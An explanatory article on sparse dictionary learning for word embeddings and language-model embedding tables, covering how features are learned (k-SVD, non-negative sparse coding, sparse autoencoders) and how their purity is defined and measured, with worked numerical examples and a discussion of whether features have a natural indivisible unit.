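# Sparse dictionary features of word embeddings, and what makes a feature pure

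## Word vectors and the features they are built from

A word vector, or word embedding, is a fixed list of numbers, typically 300, that represents a word. Words with related meanings have similar lists, so a program can calculate that "doctor" is closer to "nurse" than to "granite". People can't interpret any single number in the list on its own. Sparse dictionary learning rewrites each word vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a larger learned set. These directions are called features, and many of them have a meaning people can recognize, such as fruit or superlative adjectives. Researchers would like each feature to be "pure", which roughly means that it covers only one concept. Purity has no settled technical definition, and a feature that looks pure by one test can fail another.

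### Vectors from the company words keep

Word vectors are based on the linguist J. R. Firth's 1957 idea that a word's meaning shows in the words around it. "Doctor" and "physician" both appear near "hospital", "patient" and "prescribed", while "granite" does not. A program can collect these patterns from billions of words of text, and two methods for condensing them into short vectors became standard.

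The first, word2vec, came out in 2013. It starts with a random vector for every word and adjusts the vectors as it moves through the text. In its best-known variant, each adjustment raises the dot product (the sum of the products of corresponding numbers) between a word's vector and those of its neighbours, and lowers the dot product with the vectors of randomly drawn words. GloVe, from 2014, starts from the finished table of counts and fits vectors whose dot products match the logarithm of how often two words occur together. Both methods produce one vector per word, whatever the word means in a given sentence, so the "spring" in a mattress and the "spring" after winter have the same vector.

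A language model such as GPT-2 also contains a table of vectors. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in its embedding table, a matrix with one vector per token. In the smallest GPT-2, the table has about 50,000 vectors of 768 numbers each. This table is the model's first layer of weights, and the model learns it along with all its other weights by training to predict the next token. A token's vector in the table is the same in every text. Later layers mix in information from the surrounding tokens, so the vectors they compute, called activations, change with context.

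None of these tables has coordinates that a person can interpret. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) picked a few words at random, found the coordinates on which each has its largest values, and listed the other words with large values there. For one of the top GloVe coordinates for "mathematics", the list was "kashmir, algorithms, heat, computational", and the same coordinate was also among the top ones for "remote". In word2vec, "mathematics" had a large value on the same coordinate as "leukemia", "enterprises" and "wingspan".

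There are two reasons to expect this. First, word2vec and GloVe training uses the vectors only through their dot products, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together, so the choice of axes is arbitrary. This argument holds only roughly for a language model, since some of its components treat coordinates one by one. Second, a vocabulary involves far more than 300 concepts, so even the best rotation could not give each concept its own axis.

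### A word vector as a sum

Dictionary learning drops the axes and starts from a hypothesis about how the table is organised: each word vector is approximately a sum of a few directions out of a large stock that all words share. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, write it as

x = Φα + ε

Here x is the word vector and Φ is the dictionary, a matrix whose columns are the directions of the features, each of length one. In this case, x has 300 numbers and Φ has 1,000 columns. α lists the strength of each feature, and nearly all the strengths are zero. Multiplying Φ by α means scaling each feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results. The last term, ε, is the reconstruction error, which is what remains of x after subtracting that sum.

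Sparsity is how few of a word's strengths are nonzero. Researchers usually report the reconstruction error as a squared length, or instead report the share of the variance in the table that the sums account for. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) used dictionaries with eight times as many features as coordinates, and their sums accounted for over 90% of the variance in the embedding tables of every model they tried.

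Requiring few terms makes the equation informative, because a dictionary with more directions than coordinates offers endless ways to write the same vector. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates and the dictionary holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) is then three times the first plus four times the second. It is also five times the third, and infinitely many combinations of all three produce it too. The combination with the fewest features uses the third direction alone.

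Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, raise the same difficulty about the word "tie". Its vector alone does not determine its parts. The parts become definite only when the vectors for the whole vocabulary must be built from one limited set of directions (about 2,000 in their work). The clothing part of "tie" must then be a direction that can also help make up the vectors for "shoe" and "jacket".

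Most versions also forbid negative strengths. Subramanian and colleagues defend this by noting that someone describing Pittsburgh would mention its bridges and erratic weather, but not that it lacks the Statue of Liberty. Arora and colleagues allowed negative strengths and found that most strengths were nonnegative anyway. The restriction applies only to the strengths, so the directions can have negative entries, as they do in Zhang and colleagues' dictionary.

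Arora and colleagues use a simplified model of text to partly explain why a word vector would be a sum, even though the procedure that produces it is nonlinear. In their model, every stretch of text has a topic, represented by a vector c, and the chance that a word w with vector v appears there is proportional to exp(c·v). They show that under this model a word's vector is, up to one fixed linear transformation, the average of the vectors of the words found around it. An average over all the occurrences of "tie" is a weighted average over its senses. If two thirds of the occurrences concern neckwear and one third concern drawn matches, the vector for "tie" is close to two thirds of a hypothetical neckwear vector plus one third of a hypothetical match vector.

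That is a good argument for word senses, but it does not obviously extend to directions for "past tense" or "superlative", which are not senses of any word. For those directions, evidence for the hypothesis has to come from the contents of the learned dictionaries and from direct tests of the embedding tables.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) traces attempts to extract readable concepts from word statistics back to 1989. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues introduced non-negative sparse embeddings, made by factorising co-occurrence statistics. Faruqui and colleagues (2015) instead converted existing word vectors into "sparse overcomplete" ones, where overcomplete means having more features than coordinates. Arora and colleagues called their directions "discourse atoms" and linked them to word senses. SPINE replaced the older algorithms with a sparse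 autoencoder, a small neural network that has to reproduce its input after passing it through a layer where few units are active. Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and a large literature followed. In October 2023, Deng and colleagues applied sparse coding without an autoencoder to the embedding tables of GPT-2, BERT and other models, and in 2024 researchers applied sparse autoencoders to embedding tables too.

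### Reading a feature and reading a word

The strengths for all the words form a table with a row for each feature and a column for each word. People use a dictionary almost entirely by reading along a row or down a column.

Reading a row means listing the words on which the feature is strongest. In the dictionary that Zhang and colleagues learned from GloVe vectors, the list for feature 59 begins "hospital, medical, physician, physicians, nurse, doctor", and they named it "medical". The list for feature 337 begins "strongest, funniest, largest, longest, oldest". The learning procedure produces only numbers, and a person names each feature afterwards by summarizing its list.

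A feature can look purer from its top ten words than from a longer list. Zhang and colleagues weighted each word's strength on a feature by how common the word is, then kept the top words that together made up 20% of the feature's weighted total, usually fewer than 200 words. Their "superlative" list has about 70 entries, nearly all of which fit. The "ideology" list has about 120. It starts with "nationalism, liberalism, socialism" and continues with many similar words, but it also contains "industrialization", "slavery" and the verb "promoted", none of which are in the top ten. A little under 10% of the features could not be named. Some of those were weakly active on more than a tenth of the vocabulary, and others seemed to group rare words regardless of meaning.

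A second way to read a feature, used by Arora and colleagues, is to treat its direction as a word vector and list the words whose vectors point most nearly the same way. This list often overlaps with the list of words ranked by strength, but strength measures how much of the direction is needed to build a word's vector once its other features are accounted for. A word can therefore have a fairly high strength on a feature even when its vector as a whole points elsewhere.

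In the column for "apple", Zhang and colleagues found four major features, which they labelled "technology", "fruit", "dessert" and "organism". The training text had no capital letters, so the company and the fruit share one vector, and the decomposition separates the two meanings. The rows also show this separation. "Apple" ranks fifth in a feature they named "mobile&IT", just after "ipad, iphone, ios, itunes", and eighth in a "fruit" feature, among pears, peaches and grapes.

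Features are better thought of as aspects of a word, and dictionary senses are one kind of aspect. The four features of "apple" are not four senses, because a dessert apple and an apple on a tree are the same thing mentioned in different kinds of text. Similarly, the vector for "won" contains "match", "award" and "sports" features and one for the past tense, but the word doesn't have four meanings.

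The features in a word's vector also depend on the text used for training. "King" has a noticeable "bedding" feature in GloVe vectors trained on a crawl of the web, where shops sell king-size mattresses. Zhang and colleagues did not find this feature in GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, where "king" occurred with the top words of the "royal" feature more than 30 times as often as with those of "bedding". The vector for "so" contains a feature whose top words are German, presumably because the training data included some German text, and "so" is also a German word. Neither feature is an error in the dictionary, though a reader relying on intuition about English would probably count both as errors.

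The embedding tables of language models can be read the same way. Deng and colleagues took the GPT-2 token for "season" and listed the top 20 tokens for each of its three strongest features. The first list consists mostly of forms of "episode", "season" and "podcast", including fragments such as "isode" and "odcast". The second contains seasons of the year, such as winter and summer, and the third contains units of time, such as years, months and decades. The 30 tokens nearest to "season" in the original embedding table mix all three groups and include some junk tokens. Deng and colleagues demonstrated this on two tokens that they chose for their clear meanings, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works on a typical token.

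Sparse features are not guaranteed to be readable, either. *Compressing Word Embeddings* (2015) lists the top dimensions for "motorbike" before and after the vectors are rewritten in sparse form. Before, the first dimension is about propellers and the second combines "passerine" with "1975-79". After, the first two are clearly about vehicles and motor racing, which is a large improvement, but a lower-ranked dimension contains "electrons", "pulpit" and "efta".

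### Polysemous words and polysemantic features

A polysemous word, such as "apple", "tie" or "spring", has several senses. Its column should therefore contain several features, and a decomposition that gave it only one would lose information. A polysemantic feature, by contrast, is impure because it is active on several unrelated concepts. Its row might list "pear, iphone, grape, android".

The second term comes from work on language and vision models, where researchers kept finding single neurons that respond to unrelated things. One explanation, described by Deng and colleagues, is that a network can use one neuron to represent several features with little loss if those features rarely occur together. This sharing is called superposition. Dictionary learning is an attempt to undo it, but a learned feature can also be polysemantic.

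This confusion leads to mistakes when someone judges a feature from its word list, because polysemous words look out of place in good lists. The "bedding" feature of Zhang and colleagues begins "mattress, pillow, bed, mattresses, beds, pillows, queen, ottoman, simmons". The last three words belong there, since queen is a size of bed, an ottoman is a padded footstool and Simmons makes mattresses. A quick reader might instead see a monarch, an empire and a surname, and mark the feature as mixed. "Queen" is also near the top of the "royal" and "female" lists, but this is not evidence against any of the three features, since each picks up a different part of the word's meaning. A list is evidence against a feature if it still falls into unrelated groups when every word is read in the sense that fits best.

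A word's decomposition can also be wrong even when the features in it are coherent. Arora and colleagues allowed each word five atoms. For "tie" they got one for clothing, one for league seasons, one for goalless matches, one for wires and cables, and a fifth whose nearest words are "operatic, soprano, mezzo, contralto, baritone". They count the fifth as an error and say that the algorithm often gets the last atom or two wrong. The opera atom is a very coherent direction, but it doesn't belong in the decomposition of "tie", and readers can't detect this error from a list of the atom's nearest words.

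## Deciding what "pure" means

The opera atom in the vector for "tie" has a coherent word list, but it makes the explanation of "tie" worse. Whether the atom is pure depends on the definition. Researchers use "pure", "monosemantic", "coherent" and "interpretable" for overlapping ideas, sometimes without saying how to measure them.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature monosemantic if it "responds selectively to a single coherent concept". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) applies the word to a set of features in which no two concepts share a feature, so the set must have at least as many features as there are concepts. *Position* (2025) calls a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. This is stricter than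 selectivity, since the feature must also be active whenever the concept is present. *BehaviorBox* (2025) lists "coherent" and "fine-grained" as separate requirements, so a coherent feature can still be broad.

Researchers measure purity in at least two ways. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) work with images and define class purity as the share of a feature's images that have the most common label. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses lexical purity, the share of a feature's 20 strongest tokens that are one token and its variants. An excellent feature for the whole of medicine would therefore have low lexical purity.

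These terms refer to five properties, and a feature can have some without the others. Its top words may share a concept. All the words it is active on may share that concept, including those on which it is weakest. It may be active on every word that belongs to the concept. Its direction may match one that was actually used to make the vectors. Adding or removing the feature may change only that concept.

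An invented feature illustrates the differences. It is active on ten words, with these strengths: hospital 9, nurse 8, doctor 8, clinic 7, ambulance 6, patient 5, vehicle 3, bus 2, driver 1, taxi 1. It is inactive on the vocabulary's other six medical words: surgeon, physician, pharmacy, ward, vaccine and fever. In the formulas below, α(w) is the feature's strength on the word w, and C is the set of words that belong to the concept, here the twelve medical words.

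### Agreement among the top words

agreement = (number of the top n words that are in C) / n

The top five words are all medical, so agreement is 100%. For the top ten it is 60%, because the transport words start in seventh place. Both figures are correct and differ only in the choice of n. Someone who reads only the top five will name the feature "medical" and never see the transport words.

A large n can lower the score of a feature that is active on only a few words. With n = 20, a feature active only on the seven days of the week scores 7/20 = 35%, even though every word it is active on fits the concept. High agreement is also easy to get when readers name the concept from the list, because they choose C to fit the words they are about to score.

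### Precision over the whole range of strengths

precision = (sum of α(w) over the words in C) / (sum of α(w) over all words)

The ten strengths add up to 50 and the medical ones to 43, so precision is 43/50 = 86%. An unweighted version, which only counts words, gives 6/10 = 60%. Each direction has length one, so a strength is the length of the piece that the feature contributes to a word's vector. The weighted figure therefore means that 86% of the total length this feature contributes across the vocabulary goes to medical words.

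Real features show the same drop in precision at weak activations. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a feature for Arabic script that they had learned from the activations of a small language model. Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 98% where the activation was above 5, but only 25% where the feature was barely active. Even 25% is far above chance, because Arabic script makes up just 0.13% of the training tokens. Precision has to be compared with the concept's ordinary frequency, because a random selection of words would already score well for a concept as common as "noun".

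Jacquier and colleagues computed weighted and unweighted purity for image features and found weighted purity higher in every setting. For one image model, weighted purity averaged 42% and unweighted purity 24%. When more features were allowed to be active, the averages fell to 22% and 6.5%. These figures are low partly because of the labels, as explained below.

You can't tell from a feature's precision what the remainder consists of. In the hospital feature, the remaining 14% is all words about road transport, which suggests a second concept, probably brought in by "ambulance". Four unrelated words with the same strengths in their place would also give a precision of 86%. A feature active on a single word always has a precision of 100%, whatever the concept.

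Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, argue that activity on several concepts can be harmless if the strengths differ enough. They collect a feature's strengths separately for each of k concepts and compare the resulting distributions:

separability = √(JSD / log₂ k)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the entropy of all the distributions mixed together minus their average entropy. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. On a dataset of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, the average score was 0.405 for the neurons of a language model, 0.621 for a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, and 0.680 for one with about 65,000.

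The hospital feature is active on ten words. Its strengths run from 5 to 9 on the medical words and from 1 to 3 on the others, so the two groups separate completely and the score is 1. This separation is useful to a program that can apply a threshold. But a feature with strengths around 2 on sports words and around 8 on finance words would also score close to 1, and few people would call it pure after reading its word list.

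### Coverage of the concept

coverage = (number of words in C with α(w) > 0) / (number of words in C)

The feature is active on six of the twelve medical words, so its coverage is 50%. Coverage can't be measured from the feature's own word list, because the missing words aren't on it. Finding them requires an independent list of medical words.

Bricken and colleagues call this property sensitivity and looked for gaps in the Arabic feature. It did not activate on several occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. The correlation between the feature's strength and a measure of Arabic script was 0.74, which reflects both sensitivity and precision. When a feature has gaps like these, another feature in the dictionary may hold the missing information. For example, "surgeon" and "physician" might be missing from the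 hospital feature because a narrower feature for doctors has absorbed them.

A complementary measurement starts from the concept and counts the features that share it. *AlignSAE* (2025) takes the average strength of each feature on the concept's examples and converts these averages into shares B₁, B₂ and so on, which add up to one. The effective number of features is then

exp(−Σ Bᵢ ln Bᵢ)

If the medical words have half their strength on one feature and a quarter on each of two others, the effective number is about 2.8. For an ordinary sparse autoencoder, *AlignSAE* reports effective numbers in the hundreds to thousands per concept, with almost none of the strength on the most responsive feature. Its concepts were relations, which are harder to tie to particular tokens than medicine is, so groups of words may well be spread over fewer features.

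Coverage by itself is as easy to satisfy as precision, since a feature active on the whole vocabulary covers every concept completely. The usual compromise is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of unweighted precision and coverage:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

With 60% precision and 50% coverage, F1 is 55%. If only strengths above 3 count as active, the four transport words drop out. Precision rises to 100%, coverage stays at 50%, and F1 rises to 67%. Changing the threshold can therefore make the same feature look considerably better.

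### Match with a true direction

Word lists show whether people recognize a concept. They can't show whether the feature's direction is one of the pieces from which the vectors were really put together. If φ is the learned direction and a is the true one, both of length one, the measurement is their cosine similarity:

match = φ · a

Nobody knows the true directions in a real embedding table, so this check works only on constructed data. A researcher chooses the directions, mixes them into artificial vectors, runs dictionary learning on those vectors and compares the learned directions with the chosen ones. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) count a true direction as recovered if its match with some learned direction exceeds a chosen threshold.

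Suppose the hospital feature came from such an experiment, with a true medical direction (1, 0) and a true transport direction (0, 1), and the learned direction is (0.96, 0.28). Its match with the medical direction is 0.96, which would pass a threshold of 0.9. But it also has a transport component of 0.28, so every word with the feature receives some transport as well.

A perfect match of directions doesn't guarantee correct strengths either. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three true features in two coordinates, where the second and third point in opposite directions. The true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, so the second and third features largely cancel in the vector, leaving 0.2. The autoencoder has all three directions exactly right but returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature now looks weaker than the first,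 and the third has disappeared. For this reason, Peng and colleagues also check activity, using the F1 score between the inputs on which the true feature is active and those on which the learned one exceeds a threshold.

Cui and colleagues set a higher bar they call full recovery, which requires the learned strengths to equal the true ones, apart from the order of the features and extra features that stay at zero. They prove that a simplified autoencoder achieves this when the true features are so sparse that hardly any input contains two at once. Word vectors seem less sparse than that, since "apple" has four major features in the GloVe dictionary described above. Success on very sparse artificial data is therefore weak evidence about an embedding table.

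### Selective editing

To remove a feature from a word's vector, one subtracts the feature's direction times its strength. To add it, one increases the strength. If the feature covers one concept, the edit should affect that concept and leave the rest alone. Fereidouni and colleagues measure this with a program that assigns inputs to concepts:

Δ = D − D′

D is the drop in accuracy on the target concept after the edit, and D′ is the average drop on the other concepts. Suppose that removing the hospital feature lowers a topic classifier's accuracy by 40 points on medical words and by an average of 5 points on 13 other topics. Then Δ = D − D′ = 35 points. The 5-point average could come from slight damage to every other topic, or from a 65-point drop on transport and no change on the other 12, since 65/13 = 5. Δ is the same in both cases, and it doesn't measure damage to concepts outside the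 test.

The other criteria help predict the effect of removing the feature. Removing it shifts the embedding of "hospital" by a length of 9 and that of "taxi" by 1, and 86% of the total change falls on medical words. "Surgeon" and the five other medical words on which the feature is inactive don't change, so they remain as medical as before.

The editing method also matters. Fereidouni and colleagues compared edits to sparse autoencoder features with edits to a model's own neurons. When they switched off the most relevant units completely, editing the autoencoder features worked better in only 19 of 40 comparisons. It worked better in 38 of 40 when they used a gentler method, which estimates how likely a given strength is to have come from the target concept and suppresses it in proportion. Applied to the hospital feature, this method would suppress a strength of 8 and leave a strength of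 1 mostly intact, so it would barely affect "taxi".

Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero inside its language model. The model then got worse at predicting tokens in Arabic script, but better at predicting a full stop in the same passage. An effect like this is evidence that the model uses the feature. You can't get that evidence from a list of words, because a feature might reflect a pattern in the text that doesn't affect the model's output.

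### How the scores depend on the list of concepts

All of these measurements except the match with a true direction require someone to decide which words belong to which concept, and small decisions can have large effects. An ambulance, for example, is both a vehicle and medical equipment. If we count "ambulance" as a vehicle word instead of a medical one, the medical strengths add up to 37 and precision falls from 86% to 74%, although the feature hasn't changed.

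Dividing a concept has a larger effect. Suppose the list has no "medical" entry and instead separates medical people (nurse, doctor, patient), medical places (hospital, clinic) and medical vehicles (ambulance). The strengths are then 21, 16 and 6, with 7 left for ordinary transport. The largest share is 21/50 = 42%, so a feature that counted as medical now looks mixed.

| List of concepts | Largest share of strength | Coverage of that concept |
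|---|---|---|
| Medical, transport | 43/50 = 86% | 6/12 = 50% |
| The same, with "ambulance" under transport | 37/50 = 74% | 5/11 = 45% |
| Medical people, medical places, medical vehicles, ordinary transport | 21/50 = 42% | 3/5 = 60% |
| Nouns, other words (in a vocabulary with 5,000 nouns) | 50/50 = 100% | 10/5,000 = 0.2% |

Merging two concepts can never lower the largest share, so precision can always be raised to 100% by making the concepts broad enough. Coverage gives some protection against this, because it falls sharply when a concept becomes as broad as "noun".

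Purity also depends on the rule for picking the main concept. Jacquier and colleagues choose the label with the most activating examples and only then weight by strength. On the list with divided medical concepts, their rule would select ordinary transport, which has four words against three for medical people, giving a weighted purity of 7/50 = 14%.

The effect can be severe with the ImageNet labels behind their published figures. More than a hundred of the 1,000 labels are dog breeds. A feature equally active on all dogs and on nothing else would have a class purity below 1% because it doesn't distinguish between breeds, even though it identifies dogs well.

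Comparisons between datasets have the same weakness. Fereidouni and colleagues took the 80 units with the highest average activity for each concept and measured how many were common to all the concepts. In a language model without an autoencoder, the overlap was about 38% for four parts of speech and nearly 9% for 14 classes of encyclopedia entry. A unit had to be in the top 80 for only four concepts to count towards the first figure but for 14 to count towards the second, so the gap is weak evidence of which concepts the model separates better. Comparing the model to an autoencoder on the same set of concepts is sound, and for parts of speech the overlap fell from 38% to about 18% with the autoencoder.

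### The dispute over indivisible features

The medical words can be divided into people, places and vehicles, the people into staff and patients, and the staff into smaller groups. Researchers disagree about whether the dividing has a natural stopping point. If it does, the vectors determine the right list of concepts, and a pure feature corresponds to a single concept on that list.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an "idealized set of features" that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary were unlimited in size. On this view, a small dictionary summarizes roughly the same set with less specific features. The researchers also found that similar features recur across models. When they matched each feature learned from one model with the most similar feature from a second model trained from a different random start, the median correlation was 0.72, compared with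 0.46 for individual neurons.

Peng and colleagues have the best argument for indivisible features. In their example, a person with a small vocabulary sees a tree beside a sidewalk most mornings. The single word "sidewalktree" would usually save effort. But when a tree appears without a sidewalk, the person would need both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", which is no improvement on "tree" and "sidewalk". If concepts occur in enough different combinations, an efficient vocabulary has to contain a separate word for each concept.

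They prove a precise version of this, assuming that every input is exactly a sum of at most K features from a set of M. They also assume that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely, and that the directions are distinct enough for the strengths to be recoverable. Then no dictionary can describe all the inputs exactly with fewer than K features per input. Any dictionary with fewer than M features needs at least 2K of them for some input. A dictionary that also has M features and uses at most K per input must be the original one, perhaps in a different order.

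A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximate. With a suitable sparsity, they should contain the most common indivisible features, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoders had a match at all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text had 26–59% of their features in common. With principal component analysis, an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was mostly 0% and never above 15%. Some broad features that disappeared at medium sizes came back in the largest dictionaries alongside their narrower relatives.

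Leask and colleagues reject the idea that autoencoders produce such a set. They call units canonical if they are unique, complete and indivisible, and they test the last two properties. They tested completeness by moving single features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Features that resembled nothing in the smaller autoencoder usually improved its reconstruction. One such feature was active on the phrase "make sure". This shows that small dictionaries miss some features, but Peng and colleagues expect that too, so this result doesn't decide between the two sides.

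Their test of indivisibility is more damaging. They trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 features, on the 49,152 directions of a large autoencoder. It broke each original direction into a sum of about four new ones. The parts of the Albert Einstein direction included scientists, famous people, astronomy, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the matching original feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled features that small autoencoders learn directly.

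Leask and colleagues attribute this to the pressure for sparsity. If each input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, six features are enough to describe the inputs, with two active at a time. A dictionary with room for nine features can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. These composite features make the description sparser but add no information.

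This seems to contradict the theorem, which rules out sparser descriptions of that kind, but the two cases differ in how the features' strengths vary. A single "blue square" direction reproduces every blue square exactly if blue and square are always either present or absent, but not if the amounts of blue and squareness vary independently. In that case, the separate features are necessary. Resolving the disagreement therefore depends partly on how varied the combinations in real data are, and the answer may differ from one concept to another.

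The decomposition of Einstein is also inconclusive. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45% could include something specific to Einstein. Bricken and colleagues also observed that related features tend to have similar directions, so a second autoencoder would find common parts among scientists even if the model treated each scientist as a unit. Leask and colleagues studied two language models, did not include the largest autoencoders, and say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

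The persistence that Peng and colleagues found doesn't establish that a feature is pure. A composite could also return at every autoencoder size if its parts nearly always occur together. The two sets of results may be compatible, since large autoencoders could keep the features of small ones and add composites of them.

The case for indivisible features is weaker for word vectors than for texts. Neither group tested embedding tables, and a table can't meet the uniqueness theorem's condition as stated, because it is a finite list and the strengths can't vary freely. Even a relaxed condition would require far more vectors than a table has. A dictionary of 2,000 features with five per word allows about 265 trillion combinations, while GPT-2's table has about 50,000 vectors. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that "medical" is a more correct feature than "medical people". Until someone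 has better evidence, the person judging the features has to choose how fine-grained they should be and state that choice.

### Which criterion for which purpose

Precision matters most when the purpose of labelling features is to help people browse a dictionary. Weighted precision is suitable if the label appears only next to words on which the feature is strong. If the label appears wherever the strength is above zero, "taxi" gets the label "medical", and the unweighted figure of 60% is more accurate. In either case, whoever writes the label should read some weak words as well as the top ones. Low coverage does little harm as long as the label doesn't imply that the feature covers every medical word.

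Someone who wants to find all the medical words in a vocabulary needs coverage first. The hospital feature misses half of them, and no threshold will recover them, but combining it with a feature for doctors might. F1 gives equal weight to missed words and wrong ones, which suits a general comparison of features but not a search whose results a person will check. That person can easily remove wrong words but may never find the missed ones.

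Weighted precision is a quick first check before editing because it measures how much of the change would fall on the intended words. The decision should be based on the edit's actual effects, with damage reported for each of the other concepts as well as on average. Coverage also matters if the aim is to remove a concept completely.

Claims about a model need the most evidence. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) try to show that a concept is reliably present when its feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour accordingly. They acknowledge that the presence of a concept in a text is hard to measure rigorously, and for abstract concepts they rely on another model's ratings from 0 to 3. Their two conditions leave out coverage, so meeting them supports "the model has a feature for this concept" but not "this feature is where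 the model represents the concept". Recovering true directions from constructed data adds support for the learning method, but not for any particular feature. Word2vec and GloVe vectors have no surrounding language model whose behaviour one could change, so a claim about one of their features can only be about the table of vectors and the text behind it.

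## Learning a dictionary from an embedding table

The features learned from an embedding table depend on the algorithm and on how the vectors are prepared. Some of these choices also make features look purer without changing the vectors.

### From the table to a finished dictionary

The first step is to choose the vectors. Arora and colleagues made their own 300-dimensional vectors from a Wikipedia corpus of 3 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues mainly used ready-made GloVe vectors, and found broadly similar features with word2vec and fastText vectors. With fastText, however, "sing" had an abnormally high strength on a feature for the present tense. This is because fastText builds a word's vector partly from vectors for short strings of letters, and "sing" contains "ing". A reader might blame the dictionary for this mistake, which was already in the vectors.

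The next step is to choose the vocabulary. Embedding tables contain names, misspellings, numbers and, in language models, fragments of words, and most people drop some of these before fitting. Subramanian and colleagues kept the 17,000 most frequent words, fitting on 15,000 of them and using the other 2,000 to choose settings. Templeton (2020) kept 30,000 in *Word Equations*. Filtering makes word lists tidier, partly by removing words that don't fit, so a purity score applies only to the words that were kept. For example, a filter for whole English words would remove fragments such as "isode" and "odcast" from the GPT-2 lists of Deng and colleagues, but GPT-2 would still have those tokens.

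Centring means subtracting the average vector from every word's vector. Word vectors tend to share a component, and without centring the dictionary may need a feature active on nearly every word to rebuild that component. Scaling usually means dividing each vector by its length. Fitting minimizes squared error, so without scaling, a vector twice as long as another contributes four times as much error when the dictionary misses the same fraction of both. Templeton centred and scaled the vectors. Zhang and colleagues mention no centring, and their vectors had an average length of about 7.2.

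Every word appears once in the table, however common it is, so fitting a dictionary requires choosing how often to draw each word. Zhang and colleagues drew words in proportion to their frequency in ordinary text. They made 200,000 updates with 100 words each, or 20 million draws. "The", which makes up roughly 5% of English text, would be drawn about a million times, and a word that occurs once in ten million words would be drawn about twice. The dictionary therefore fits common words closely and may hardly fit rare ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this produced some of the features they couldn't name. Drawing all words equally often also has a drawback. Most words in a large vocabulary are rare, so most draws would go to words whose vectors come from little text.

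After fitting, the last step is to discard useless features. A dead feature has a strength of zero on every word, so removing it changes nothing. Arora and colleagues discarded roughly 100 atoms, some of which were active on a large number of words, while others had no word's vector close to them. They think these atoms exist because a simple model of topics can't account for patterns that come from grammar and very common words. Removing these atoms does have an effect, because they had taken up some of the five places available to each word, and the words that used them are harder to reconstruct without them. A reconstruction error measured before this step and a purity measured after it therefore apply to different dictionaries.

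### k-SVD

Fitting is difficult because the directions and the strengths are both unknown. Classical algorithms hold the directions fixed while they work out good strengths for each word separately, then hold the strengths fixed while they find the best directions, which is a routine calculation, and repeat.

Arora and colleagues used k-SVD, an algorithm from 2006. It tries to minimize

Σ_w ‖v_w − Σ_j α_wj A_j‖², with at most k nonzero strengths for each word

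Here v_w is the vector of word w, A_j is the unit-length direction of feature j, and α_wj is the strength of that feature in that word. The expression sums the squared reconstruction errors over all words. Arora and colleagues set k to 5 and used about 2,000 features.

The first half of each round finds the strengths. Checking every possible set of five features would take too much computation, so implementations usually build the set greedily. They take the direction that best matches the word's vector, subtract its contribution, find the direction that best matches what is left, and continue until they have five. The most common version also recalculates all the chosen strengths after each addition. The last choices match a small remainder that may be mostly noise. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' result for "tie", whose fifth atom was about opera. They warn that raising k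 brings in many atoms that don't correspond to any sense of the word.

The second half of the round updates the directions one at a time. For a clothing direction, the algorithm takes the words that use it, such as "tie", "shoe" and "jacket", and subtracts what their other features contribute to their embeddings. Singular value decomposition, the SVD in the algorithm's name, then finds the single direction and the strength for each word that together best fit the remainders. If there were two remainders, (3, 4) and (6, 8), the new direction would be (0.6, 0.8) and the strengths would be 5 and 10. After updating every direction, the algorithm starts another round by recalculating the strengths, and it repeats these rounds until the error stops falling noticeably.

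When k is 1, dictionary learning is a form of clustering in which each word belongs to one group. Arora and colleagues describe the general case as clustering with overlapping groups. As with ordinary clustering, the result depends on the random starting point, because the algorithm can stop at a dictionary that neither half of the cycle can improve, even though a better one exists.

### Non-negative sparse coding

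Zhang and colleagues objected to a fixed k because words differ in how many features they need. Their method charges for strength instead. It minimizes

½‖X − ΦA‖² + λ Σ_i ‖α_i‖₁, with no negative strengths

The columns of X are word vectors, and each column α_i of A lists the strengths for one word. The term ‖α_i‖₁ is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the strengths when they are non-negative. λ sets the weight of this penalty, and Zhang and colleagues chose 0.5 after trying values from 0.3 to 1. They also limited the length of each direction to at most one. Without this limit, doubling a direction's length and halving its strengths would halve its penalty without changing the rebuilt vectors.

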